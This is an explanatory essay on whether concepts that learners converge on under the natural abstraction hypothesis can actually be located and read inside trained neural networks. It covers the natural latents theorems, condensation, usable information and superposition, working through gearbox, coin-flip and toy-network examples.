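# Shared abstractions and readable abstractions: whether concepts that learners converge on can be located inside a trained network

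## What is the difference between sharing an abstraction and being able to read it?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that a wide range of learners in the same world, including people and artificial neural networks, come to use approximately the same abstractions. An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps what matters for prediction and drops the rest. For example, the temperature of a gas can replace the positions and speeds of an enormous number of molecules for most purposes. The hypothesis matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want, because what people want mostly concerns abstractions such as families, trees and jobs rather than single particles.

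People often confuse the claim that learners converge on the same concepts with the claim that a researcher can open a trained network, locate a shared concept inside it and read off its value. The second claim can be false even when the first is true.

### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network calculates its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good, and after that the weights normally stay fixed. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. In symbols, the input is a⁽⁰⁾, layer *l* computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the activation of the last layer is the output.

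The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. Anyone who has the network on a computer can print out both in full, but the lists may run to thousands of entries, and none has a label.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, where an activation with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand dimensions. In this model, the more strongly the input has the property, the further the point lies along the feature's direction. A direction can involve a single entry or all of them.

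### What the hypothesis says

John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who developed the hypothesis, stated it in three parts in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The first is that the physical world has a broad class of abstractions on which many kinds of minds converge. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions humans use. The third is that they come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance, since very little of what happens in one small patch of the world has predictable effects far away.

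*Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023), a summary and critique of Wentworth's programme, illustrates the third part with a mouse running from a cat. The movements of each hair on the cat are no use to the mouse, because noise erases their effects before they reach it. Information about the cat's position and heading does reach the mouse. A different animal with different goals would still need that information, which is the main reason to expect different learners to keep the same summaries.

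Wentworth also argues from how children learn words. There are so many ways to sort one-megabyte images into "apple" and "not apple" that a brute-force learner would need something like two to the power of a million examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word.

Jenner and his co-authors also break the hypothesis into narrower claims. They are that most learners use abstractions from the same small set, that this set is roughly discrete, that general-purpose learners can acquire any abstraction in it, and that humans and machine-learning models both draw on it. A person who has never seen snow, for example, can pick up the concept after a few snowfalls. Jenner and his co-authors described the machine-learning evidence as mixed on whether networks learn the same representations. All of these claims concern which information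 a learner keeps, not where in a network it is stored or in what form.

### The two claims, stated precisely

Convergence is a relation between two learners. Each learner's model of the world contains latents, which are unobserved variables that help explain what the learner observes. Two learners converge on an abstraction when each one's latent is a function of the other's. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which such functions must exist. Because real learners will rarely match exactly, the paper also allows an approximate version, in which the uncertainty left about one latent, once the other is known, stays below a small ε.

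The definition doesn't mention layers or weights, and would apply just as well to two people. It is also weaker than it sounds, because a function can exist without anyone being able to compute it. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply and practically impossible to undo. A number and its scrambled version carry exactly the same information, but someone who has only the scrambled version can't practically recover the number. When people say that two minds share a concept, they mean that translating between them is fairly easy. The theory's results can't express this because they are all stated in terms of information, which Jenner and colleagues consider a gap in the theory.

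To extract an abstraction from a network, an investigator needs a procedure that finds where the abstraction is located, such as a direction in the activations of the twelfth layer, and gives its value for each input. Asking a chatbot how fast a wheel is turning gives an answer but no location, and the answer may differ from the value that the rest of the network's calculation uses.

Whether an investigator can extract an abstraction depends on their labelled examples, computing power and freedom to alter activations and observe the effects. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look alike and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell which is which. A better tool can therefore make an abstraction extractable in a network that has not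 changed, but no tool can change whether two trained networks have converged.

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that if the hypothesis holds, one would expect to look inside neural networks and find representations of the natural abstractions. The host, Daniel Filan, added, "If we're good enough at looking," and Wentworth agreed, saying that one would need the mathematics and would need to know how to use it. The problem of extraction is how to meet that condition. Jenner and colleagues also move from shared concepts to readable ones when they write that, if the hypothesis is true, AI systems would have simple internal representations of many human concepts. Convergence as defined above also allows complicated representations.

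The reverse inference, from being able to read an abstraction to concluding that it is shared, is sounder. Wentworth and Lorell cite the human-interpretable structure found in present-day networks as evidence that humans and networks converge. If a person can reliably read a human concept out of a network, and the reading survives the usual checks, they have good grounds for saying that the network holds that concept.

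### A gear in two networks

Jenner and colleagues use a rotating gear to explain what counts as a natural abstraction. Information about the gear's rotational velocity ω and its temperature T is present throughout the gear. For example, one can estimate ω from any small patch, using the average velocity of the atoms there and the distance to the axle. The exact jitter of one atom can't be estimated from the rest of the gear, and no sensible learner tracks it. One could also invent a learner that tracks only some blend aω + bT, but according to the natural abstraction hypothesis, learners settle on ω and T separately rather than on such a blend.

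Two networks could be trained separately to forecast the behaviour of a gearbox, each with a two-entry layer that encodes both ω and T (in units that make their sizes comparable). Network A stores ω in the first entry and T in the second. Network B stores the sum ω + T in the first entry and the difference ω − T in the second. For a gear with ω = 3 and T = 5, the activation is (3, 5) in A and (8, −2) in B.

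A and B converge perfectly. Half the sum of B's entries is 3, half their difference is 5, and B is just as easy to calculate from A. If the gear warms up to T = 7 and keeps its speed, A goes to (3, 7), and an investigator can see that the second entry tracks temperature. B goes to (10, −4). Both entries have moved, although only one property of the gear has changed, so an investigator who checks B entry by entry will find no entry that tracks speed alone or temperature alone. Someone with a few dozen recordings of known speed could quickly work out the right combination of entries. B is readable to that person but not to the investigator who checks single entries, even though its agreement with A is the same in both cases.

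*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) assumes that two systems usually differ in this way, with their features laid out along dissimilar directions. It acknowledges a partial counterargument from neuroscience, since some visual cells respond to strikingly similar things across individuals and even species. In support of the assumption, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to studies of language models in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. This is close to the case of A and B, which compute the same thing in different places.

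### Six levels of claim about a feature

"The network has the concept of rotational velocity" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store features along overlapping directions, sorts such claims into six levels. Here is what each level means for velocity in network B.

1. *Represented.* The activation carries some statistical information about velocity. To show this, an investigator fits a decoder, meaning any rule that turns an activation into a guess, and checks on fresh examples that it beats a predictor that never sees the activation, such as one that always guesses the average speed.

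2. *Accessible.* A decoder of a stated kind recovers the velocity to a stated accuracy. The measure is R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the velocity), which is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for the constant guess. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to predict a named property from activations. The investigator has to say which decoders count, because a property that defeats every linear rule may yield to a more elaborate one.

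3. *Identified.* The investigator has recovered the velocity direction itself from a sample of activations, up to harmless changes of order, sign and scale. With artificial data the test is direct, since the experimenter chose the true directions and can compare. In a trained network nobody knows the true directions, so the claim has to lean on a mathematical result whose assumptions the network satisfies.

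4. *Substitutable.* The investigator rebuilds the activation from the estimated features, puts the rebuilt version in place of the original and runs the rest of the network. The claim stands if the behaviour stays the same.

5. *Causally used.* The test is an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation or weight followed by a measurement of the output. If B really uses velocity, then raising the velocity component and holding temperature fixed should move the forecast position of the gear forward and leave the forecast of its heat alone.

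6. *Faithfully explained.* An account of the network in terms of its features predicts what will happen, inside the network and at its output, under changes that played no part in building the account. The investigator writes the predictions down first and runs the interventions afterwards.

Shi and colleagues call the levels "evidential commitments", meaning that a claim at one level need not imply the others. Suppose an investigator decides that network B's true features are the sum and the difference. Rebuilding the activation from those two numbers reproduces it perfectly, so the account passes the substitution test, even though the features the investigator was looking for are ω and T. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments on language models that arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle. When researchers replaced the circular part of the activation, the models'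 answers on two simple tasks changed. This is evidence that the models use the circular part to produce their answers, but it does not identify every feature underlying the circle.

People most often go wrong by assuming that accessible information is also causally used. Hu and colleagues cite work in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their training task did not require, and other work in which a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity in large parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will categorise it.

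Even a successful intervention doesn't settle what the altered part does. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain makes the bird's song break down at once, but permanent damage to that region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so its effect is larger than the silenced region's own contribution. In language models, disabling a component can instead make its contribution look too small, because later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input.

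Joshi and colleagues draw a similar grading from the theory of causation, with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their running example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If activations in a layer correlate with refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect for the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. The top rung concerns single cases, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with. Joshi and colleagues find that published work regularly describes evidence from the bottom rung in terms that belong to the upper two.

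Convergence alone puts a concept near the bottom of the six-level scale. Suppose network B and a human engineer converge on rotational velocity. Then some function turns B's latent into the engineer's, and if B's latent is present in the layer under study, velocity is represented there. Velocity is also accessible, but only in the trivial sense that allows every conceivable decoder, including those nobody could find or run. The latent may be only partly present in that layer, since a network may build a feature gradually over many layers. Convergence does not establish levels three to six, because it neither supplies the direction that represents velocity nor shows that the network's output depends on it.

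### Four combinations

Neither claim implies the other, so all four combinations are possible. In the table below, "shared" means that the network and people converge on the abstraction, and "readable" means that people can extract it with the tools they have.

Only the two mixed cases need an argument. Wentworth gave an example of a concept that is shared but unreadable, in which a network could perform optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, so that the middle looks like pure noise. He doubts that training favours such networks, and expects it to select for strategies that still work when the data shift a little. As an example of concepts that are readable but not shared, Joshi and colleagues mention chess concepts that researchers extracted from a machine and that later improved grandmasters' play. Because their play improved, the grandmasters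 evidently did not share these concepts beforehand. They did once they had learned them, so an entry in the "not shared" rows may be only temporary.

| Shared with people? | Readable by people? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Network A, which keeps the gear's rotational velocity in an entry of its own |
| Yes | No | A gearbox network that tracks velocity but encrypts it between the first layer and the last |
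| No | Yes | A machine's chess concepts, before grandmasters learned them |
| No | No | A blend of velocity and temperature that one network happens to use, scrambled across many layers, for which nobody has a name or a labelled example |

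## What do the convergence theorems prove, and what do they leave out?

The most developed mathematical argument for convergence is the natural latents paper by Wentworth and Lorell. It starts from a puzzle that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures. For example, two engineers could make the same predictions about a gearbox even though one thinks in terms of speed and heat and the other in terms of quantities that nobody has named. Wentworth and Lorell work out when the first engineer can be certain that her concepts are a function of the second's, whatever the second's are.

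### Mediation and redundancy

The two agents in the paper are Alice and Bob. Both are Bayesian, meaning that they hold probabilities and update them as evidence comes in. What they observe comes in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as sensor readings from two well-separated patches of a gear. Alice explains the readings with a latent Λ_A and Bob with a latent Λ_B. They make the same predictions, so for every possible set of readings x,

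P(x | Alice's model) = P(x | Bob's model).

They may disagree about the rest of the world, and they may have learned what they know from different sources.

The paper also assumes that each agent's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common. This is the mediation condition. Once the value of the latent is fixed, the parts are independent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Rolls of a die with an unknown bias are the standard example. Early rolls are evidence about later ones only because they are evidence about the bias, so someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about later rolls from the early ones.

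The redundancy condition is that each part alone is enough to fix the latent, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle is redundant in this sense over small patches of its photograph, since any one patch is enough to tell the colour. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly does, because any fair-sized chunk of the gas gives the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent. For the gear in the previous section, the natural latent over two distant patches would be the pair (ω, T), where ω is the gear's rotational velocity and T is its temperature.

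### The theorem and its proof

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ must be a function of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell explain this by treating Λ as the only route for information between the two parts. Both parts contain the information in Λ′, so it must have passed through Λ, and Λ must contain it too.

The paper proves this with diagrams, but the exact case has a short proof. When the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these are the same variable, Λ′, computed in two ways. A variable that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

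A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant latent, because it contains every other redundant latent. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, which is how the previous section defined convergence.

Alice usually won't know what latent Bob uses. The paper's second theorem, on guaranteed translatability, covers this case. If she knows only that Bob shares her predictions and that his latent mediates, she can be sure that her own mediating latent is a function of his if and only if hers is natural. The "if" half is the first theorem. The "only if" half holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates because fixing its value leaves nothing in it to vary with X₂. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore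 be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem requires little of Bob, since he can use X₁, which is raw data. If he stores his recording of one patch of the gear and never works out a speed from it, he still counts as having a latent that determines Alice's. The theorem guarantees only that Alice's concept is a function of what Bob keeps, and he may keep a great deal more.

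Convergence in both directions requires both agents to have natural latents, and none of these theorems shows that training produces them. Jenner and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the programme had no "selection theorem" for its main claim, that is, no proof that training or evolution favours learners that use natural abstractions. The 2025 paper gives an intuitive argument instead. A system that must pass its information through a narrow channel should tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a system with unreliable inputs should tend to track what all the inputs share.

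A natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly.

### Approximation, and two thousand coin flips

The theorem also has an approximate form. The entropy H(Λ′ | Λ) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ, and it is zero when Λ′ is a function of Λ. Let ε_med be the number of bits of information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is fixed, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ′ that either part alone leaves. Then

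H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and does the same. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly (ε_med = 0). The median is approximately redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median as the first.

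Summing over all possible pairs of head counts shows that someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias lies within 0.03 of a half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then up to one bit, which gives an average of roughly 0.06 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Tracking the errors for the two batches separately lowers the bound to 0.058, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

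The coin also shows that the result holds in only one direction. The bias nearly determines the median, but knowing that most flips came up heads tells us only that the bias is somewhere in roughly the upper half of its range.

Jenner and colleagues had objected that the earlier theorems held only in infinite limits. Their example was a gear, whose speed matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. A theorem about two finite parts with explicit errors answers much of that objection.

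The theorem is much less robust to small disagreements about predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost sure that the channel copies its input perfectly, and the other is almost sure that it is broken and puts out noise. Each gives the other's theory a tiny probability, so about 50 bits of evidence, very few compared with the million in the channel, would convince either agent of the other's view. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, and the second agent's is empty.

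One way of constructing the latents partly fixes this, but its error bound gets worse as the number of observed parts grows. Some readers replied that the two agents live in very different worlds, and that networks trained on slightly different data would not differ in this way. They may well be right, but a person and a network never make identical predictions, and nobody has shown how close their predictions must be for the standard version of the theorem to apply.

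Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a strict natural latent approximately exists wherever a looser, "stochastic" one does. The result would have let the clean theorem apply much more widely, but they later found a fatal flaw in the proof and marked the problem as open.

### A translation that nobody can compute

The theorem guarantees that a translating function exists. It puts no limit on the cost of computing that function and doesn't identify it.

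The one-way permutation that Jenner and colleagues use, the scrambling rule from the previous section, shows how serious the missing limit is. If Bob replaces his latent Λ_B with π(Λ_B), where π is the permutation, the scrambled value still determines the original, so X₁ and X₂ are still independent given his latent. If the original was a function of each part alone, so is the scrambled version. Every entropy and every ε stays the same. Bob satisfies all the conditions he satisfied before, and Alice's latent is still a function of his, but she would have to invert π to compute hers from his.

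Jenner and colleagues saw this gap in a theory stated purely in terms of information. They thought most of the existing results might carry over to a theory that covers representation, but that this could well take significant extra work and important changes. Wentworth fully agreed, and replied that representation had been his main focus for the past month and would probably remain so. The 2025 paper nevertheless measures everything in entropies and offers translatability only "in principle".

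A trained network is unlikely to contain a cryptographic scrambler, but the missing identification matters in ordinary cases too. In the gearbox example, network A stored ω and T in separate entries and network B stored their sum and difference. The theorem applies equally to both networks. It guarantees that ω is some function of B's two entries, but it doesn't specify that the function is half their sum. It doesn't even separate ω from T, because the pair (ω + T, ω − T) is just as natural a latent over the patches as (ω, T). Jenner and colleagues made the general point that the mathematics defines all the redundant information at once, without defining discrete parts of it.

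*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how a researcher might use the theorems on a neural network. In its example, one model represents a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and a neural network predicts the same numbers by some complicated internal process. If the researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, she knows that they encode the die's bias, possibly along with other things. If she finds activations that she can estimate from either hundred alone, the bias determines them, although they may carry only part of the information about it, such as how often a 1 or a 2 comes up. Activations that pass both tests carry the same information as the bias.

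A researcher has to find the activations first, and one of the tests, mediation, is very easy to pass. Suppose the network reads the first hundred numbers and calculates probabilities for the next hundred, one layer after another. Everything it predicts about the second hundred passes through each layer, so the complete activation of any layer mediates between the two sets. The theorem then guarantees that the bias is a function of all the numbers in that activation, perhaps thousands of them. To narrow this down to a few directions, she must search through combinations of entries. The theorem lets her test the directions she finds, but it doesn't give her a way to search for them.

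Wentworth doesn't think the results are ready for this kind of use on today's chatbots. In the comments on his and Lorell's forum post of the paper, he wrote that anyone trying to apply any of this work directly to large language models is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. He plans to work out the core of a theory of agency before applying it in practice. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a more specific reason for caution, which is that everyday concepts such as cars and trees are probably structures built from several natural latents under different conditions, and the theory of those structures was still unfinished.

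### Labels without opening the network

Because a natural latent is redundant, it can be computed from one part of the data alone. An investigator who knows the function f₁ can therefore apply it to X₁ and get the latent's value without looking at the network. For the gear, measurements of a single patch are enough to calculate ω.

If the aim is only to learn how fast the gear is turning, extraction is unnecessary. If the aim is to find ω inside the network, the investigator can now easily get labelled examples to train a probe. These would be enough to find ω in network B within minutes, but labels would not help to invert a one-way permutation. Anyone can already produce matching pairs of inputs and outputs by running the permutation forwards, and those pairs don't help to reverse it.

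Opening the network is still worthwhile when the investigator wants to know what speed the network has arrived at, which may be wrong, or when she has no access to the data. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's forum post proposed a case of the second kind. A person and an AI start with the same predictions about some future observations, and only the AI then makes those observations. If the AI's latent mediates and the person's is redundant, the person could in principle compute their own latent from the AI's without seeing the observations. Wentworth warned that he would expect the trouble with slightly different predictions to appear here.

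The same commenter noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensor data does not come close to determining. Whether a promise is sincere might be an example. No single recording is enough to establish it, so it fails the redundancy condition, and an investigator cannot label examples by applying a known function to the data.

### Which parts does the world come in?

The theorems require the observations to be divided into parts, and the choice of parts can change which latents are natural. Jenner and colleagues give an example with two particles on a line, either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. If the system is described by the two positions, each position reveals which side both particles are on, so that information is redundant.

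Physicists often describe such a system instead by its centre of mass and the difference between the particles' positions, which amounts to rotating (and stretching) the axes. Positions 3 and 5 have their centre at 4, and positions −5 and −3 have theirs at −4, but the difference is −2 in both cases. You can still tell from the centre which side the particles are on, but not from the difference, so the information is no longer redundant, even though nothing about the particles has changed.

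This is the same arithmetic that turned network A into network B, but here it has a more serious effect. Rotating the axes of the observed world can change whether the theory counts something as a natural concept, whereas rotating the axes of a network's activations only changes where the concept is, a problem that a later section takes up.

Wentworth replied that physics supplies a strongly preferred way to divide the world. Causes act locally, so it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space and time, and an agent's senses won't normally mix them that way either. Each patch can still be described in different ways, but he argued that this is harmless because re-describing a single part without losing information changes neither mediation nor redundancy.

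Jenner was tentatively sceptical. He thought it perfectly reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, although each of these quantities depends on all the particles. He also pointed out that many small local changes of description, applied one after another to overlapping neighbourhoods, add up to a change that involves very many variables, and he didn't see how to rule that out.

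The reply from locality is convincing for two patches of a gear. It is harder to apply to sentences, because a document has no equally obvious division into patches. The 2025 paper leaves the dispute open and assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to divide the observations in two.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with how a learner organises its information as well as what it knows. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The only goal is to minimise the amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

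Suppose the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need some material on differential equations. If each has its own copy, a visitor who asks about both subjects gets the same text twice, so it is better to put the material in a third notebook that carries both tags. Keeping the retrieved text short therefore produces a library of shared ideas. Ordinary compression minimises only total length, so it tends to produce an unreadable block that has to be unpacked before anyone can use it. In a follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski calls the library's property "local relevance", meaning that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

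In the probabilistic version, the questions become observed variables and the notebooks become latents, each of which contributes to a particular set of variables. The score for a set of variables is the sum of the entropies of the latents that contribute to it, counting only the entropy left in each latent once the more widely shared ones are known. This score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the variables in the set. A condensation is perfect when it reaches this minimum for every set.

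*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) compares three models of 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores very badly on most sets of points, as does a network that turns one random vector into all 36 points at once. A model with separate latents for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' common shape comes much closer to the minimum score on most sets. All three could make the same predictions, so the score depends on more than a model's predictions.

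The main result is an agreement theorem. Kirchner (2026) summarizes it in *Elementary Condensation* as saying that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on its concepts. More exactly, suppose each agent has a bundle made up of the latents for a given set of variables and for every larger set containing that set. If both agents have perfect condensations, each one's bundle is a function of the other's. Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between two natural latents is the special case where one latent is common to all the variables and everything else is noise.

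The more general theorem can separate concepts that natural latents lump together. If we observe only patches of the gear, velocity and temperature contribute to exactly the same variables, so condensation puts them in a single latent. Suppose we add a speedometer that doesn't respond to heat and a thermometer that doesn't respond to speed, and that speed and temperature vary independently. Velocity now contributes to the patches and the speedometer, while temperature contributes to the patches and the thermometer. Two agents with perfect condensations would then have to agree on velocity and temperature separately, not just on a blend of the two.

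Perfect condensation is a strong condition, and Demski notes that some data don't allow it even approximately. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes what should hold when condensation is imperfect. If the sets of variables that the latents contribute to are different enough from one another, two agents' latents should still match one to one. Otherwise, each latent of one agent should be a function of a small number of the other agent's latents.

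Eisenstat's example of the second kind is a random walk in which two modellers record the walker's position at different moments. The two records share no moments, but a few positions from one give a good idea of any position in the other. If human concepts and a network's latents are related in this way, no single latent will match a human concept, although a handful of latents together would provide it. Eisenstat says the theory needs less artificial examples, and he doubts that his strong condition fits the colours at different points of a visual scene.

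Condensation does not solve the problem of scrambled latents. Applying a one-way permutation to a latent leaves its entropy, and therefore its score, unchanged. The theory assumes that any encoding can be decoded perfectly and ignores how much computation this takes. Demski lists this omission among the theory's main limitations.

### Counting the cost of computation

One way to account for some of the complexity is to measure information by program length. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* proves a version of the natural latents theorem in these terms. If two agents each find a string that satisfies program-length versions of mediation and redundancy for the same data, a short program turns either string into the other. According to Wentworth, this version also works when the agents' predictions only approximately agree.

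A short program can take a very long time to run. For example, a few lines of code can invert a known one-way permutation by trying every possible input until one gives the right output, but for a 256-bit input that could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. There is also no general procedure for calculating the program lengths in the theorem.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deal with computing power directly. They first choose a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use. The uncertainty about Y given X is then the lowest average loss that any predictor f in the family achieves:

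H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[X](Y),

where f[X](Y) is the probability that f, having seen X, gives to the true value of Y. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a limit that no single predictor need reach.) The usable information that X provides about Y is the improvement over predicting without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X).

Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed spread of error, it equals R², the previous section's score for accessible features, multiplied by the variance of Y. When V is not too complex, an investigator can also estimate usable information from a sample, with an error that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size.

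The definition distinguishes between three gearbox networks that have the same mutual information. Suppose that ω and T are independent and have equal variance. If the observer may use only one entry of the activation, the best R² for velocity is 1 in network A and 0.5 in network B. If the observer may combine both entries linearly, it is 1 in both. The third network passes the pair through a one-way permutation with a large enough input. Its best R² would be close to zero for any family of predictors that anyone could run.

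Usable information also depends on direction. If h is a one-way function, X provides a great deal of usable information about h(X), but h(X) provides very little about X. Two learners could therefore converge in the ordinary sense even if only one could make practical use of the other's latent. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) also treats keeping information and using it efficiently as separate problems.

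Processing can also create usable information. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its Shannon information, but it makes the content available to a reader. For the same reason, as *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out, a learned representation can hold more usable information about a label than the raw input does. Usable information therefore distinguishes a Bob who has worked out the gear's speed from one who has only stored the recording, and the natural latents theorem does not.

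A convergence theorem about usable information would come much closer to what alignment researchers want, but the existing proof does not work for it as written. The proof uses the fact that if X₁ and X₂ share no information once Λ is fixed, then anything computed from X₁ alone also shares none with anything computed from X₂ alone. This follows from the data processing inequality, the rule that processing cannot add information. Xu and colleagues show that processing can add usable information.

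## How can a network hold a concept that a simple readout misses?

Usable information depends on which predictors an observer can use, and in a trained network that choice can determine whether a concept appears to be present. Suppose an investigator already knows the direction along which a network stores each feature and only has to read the features' values from the activations. (The next section covers how to find unknown directions.) In the gearbox example, network B stores the velocity ω along (1, 1) and the temperature T along (1, −1), so its activations are ω(1, 1) + T(1, −1) = (ω + T, ω − T). Anyone who knows both directions can read both values exactly. Reading gets harder when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

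### Signal and cross-talk

In the usual model, an activation h is the sum of the feature directions w, each multiplied by its feature's value f, plus a residual ξ for whatever the features leave out:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ + ξ.

Two directions overlap if their inner product, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, is not zero. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition as requiring every feature's direction to overlap with at least one other and a single decoder to recover all the values to a stated accuracy, measured by R². Network B is not in superposition because the inner product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 1 − 1 = 0, even though each of its entries responds to both velocity and temperature. A layer with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, so some directions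 must overlap once there are more than d features.

A linear readout takes the inner product of the activation with a fixed list of numbers v. For the first feature, this gives

v·h = (v·w₁)f₁ + [(v·w₂)f₂ + … + (v·wₙ)fₙ] + v·ξ.

The first term is the signal, the bracket is cross-talk from the other features, and the last term comes from the residual.

Two features can be stored in overlapping directions and still be read without cross-talk. If f₁ and f₂ are stored along w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), reading along w₁ gives f₁ + 0.6f₂, but reading along v = (1, −0.75) gives exactly f₁, because v is at right angles to w₂. The direction that reads a feature can therefore differ from the direction that stores it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, construct cases in which the two are almost perpendicular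 for every feature, though they must be closely aligned if all the vectors involved have lengths near one. When three features are spread around a plane, no direction in the plane reads one of them without cross-talk, because it would have to be at right angles to both of the others.

### Two features in one number

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of superposition, in which a one-dimensional layer stores two features. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer stores them in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂.

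One way to decode h uses the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, h is 1 and the decoder correctly outputs 1 and 0. It fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and it outputs 0 for both.

If each feature is active 1% of the time, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. The mean squared error for each feature is p² = 0.0001 and its variance is p(1 − p) = 0.0099, so

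R² = 1 − 0.0001/0.0099 ≈ 0.99.

The best linear decoder does much worse. Its estimate of the first feature is 0.01 + h/2, which is 0.51 when only that feature is active, 0.01 when neither is active, and −0.49 when only the other is active. Its R² is exactly one half, no matter how rare the features are.

A poor score from a linear probe therefore does not show that a concept is absent. The score depends partly on how the investigator marks the answers. If she uses the same linear readout but checks only whether h is above one half, she gets the first feature right in all but one case in 10,000. A probe with such a cut-off already counts as a non-linear decoder.

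Storing both features in opposite directions also lowers the network's total squared error, which averages 0.0002 instead of the 0.01 it would average if the network kept only one feature and always treated the other as absent.

### What small networks learn

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds such arrangements. They made artificial data in which each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained a small network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them, using the same weights for both steps and a ReLU at the end. Because they had made the features themselves, they could look up the direction that represented each one in the network.

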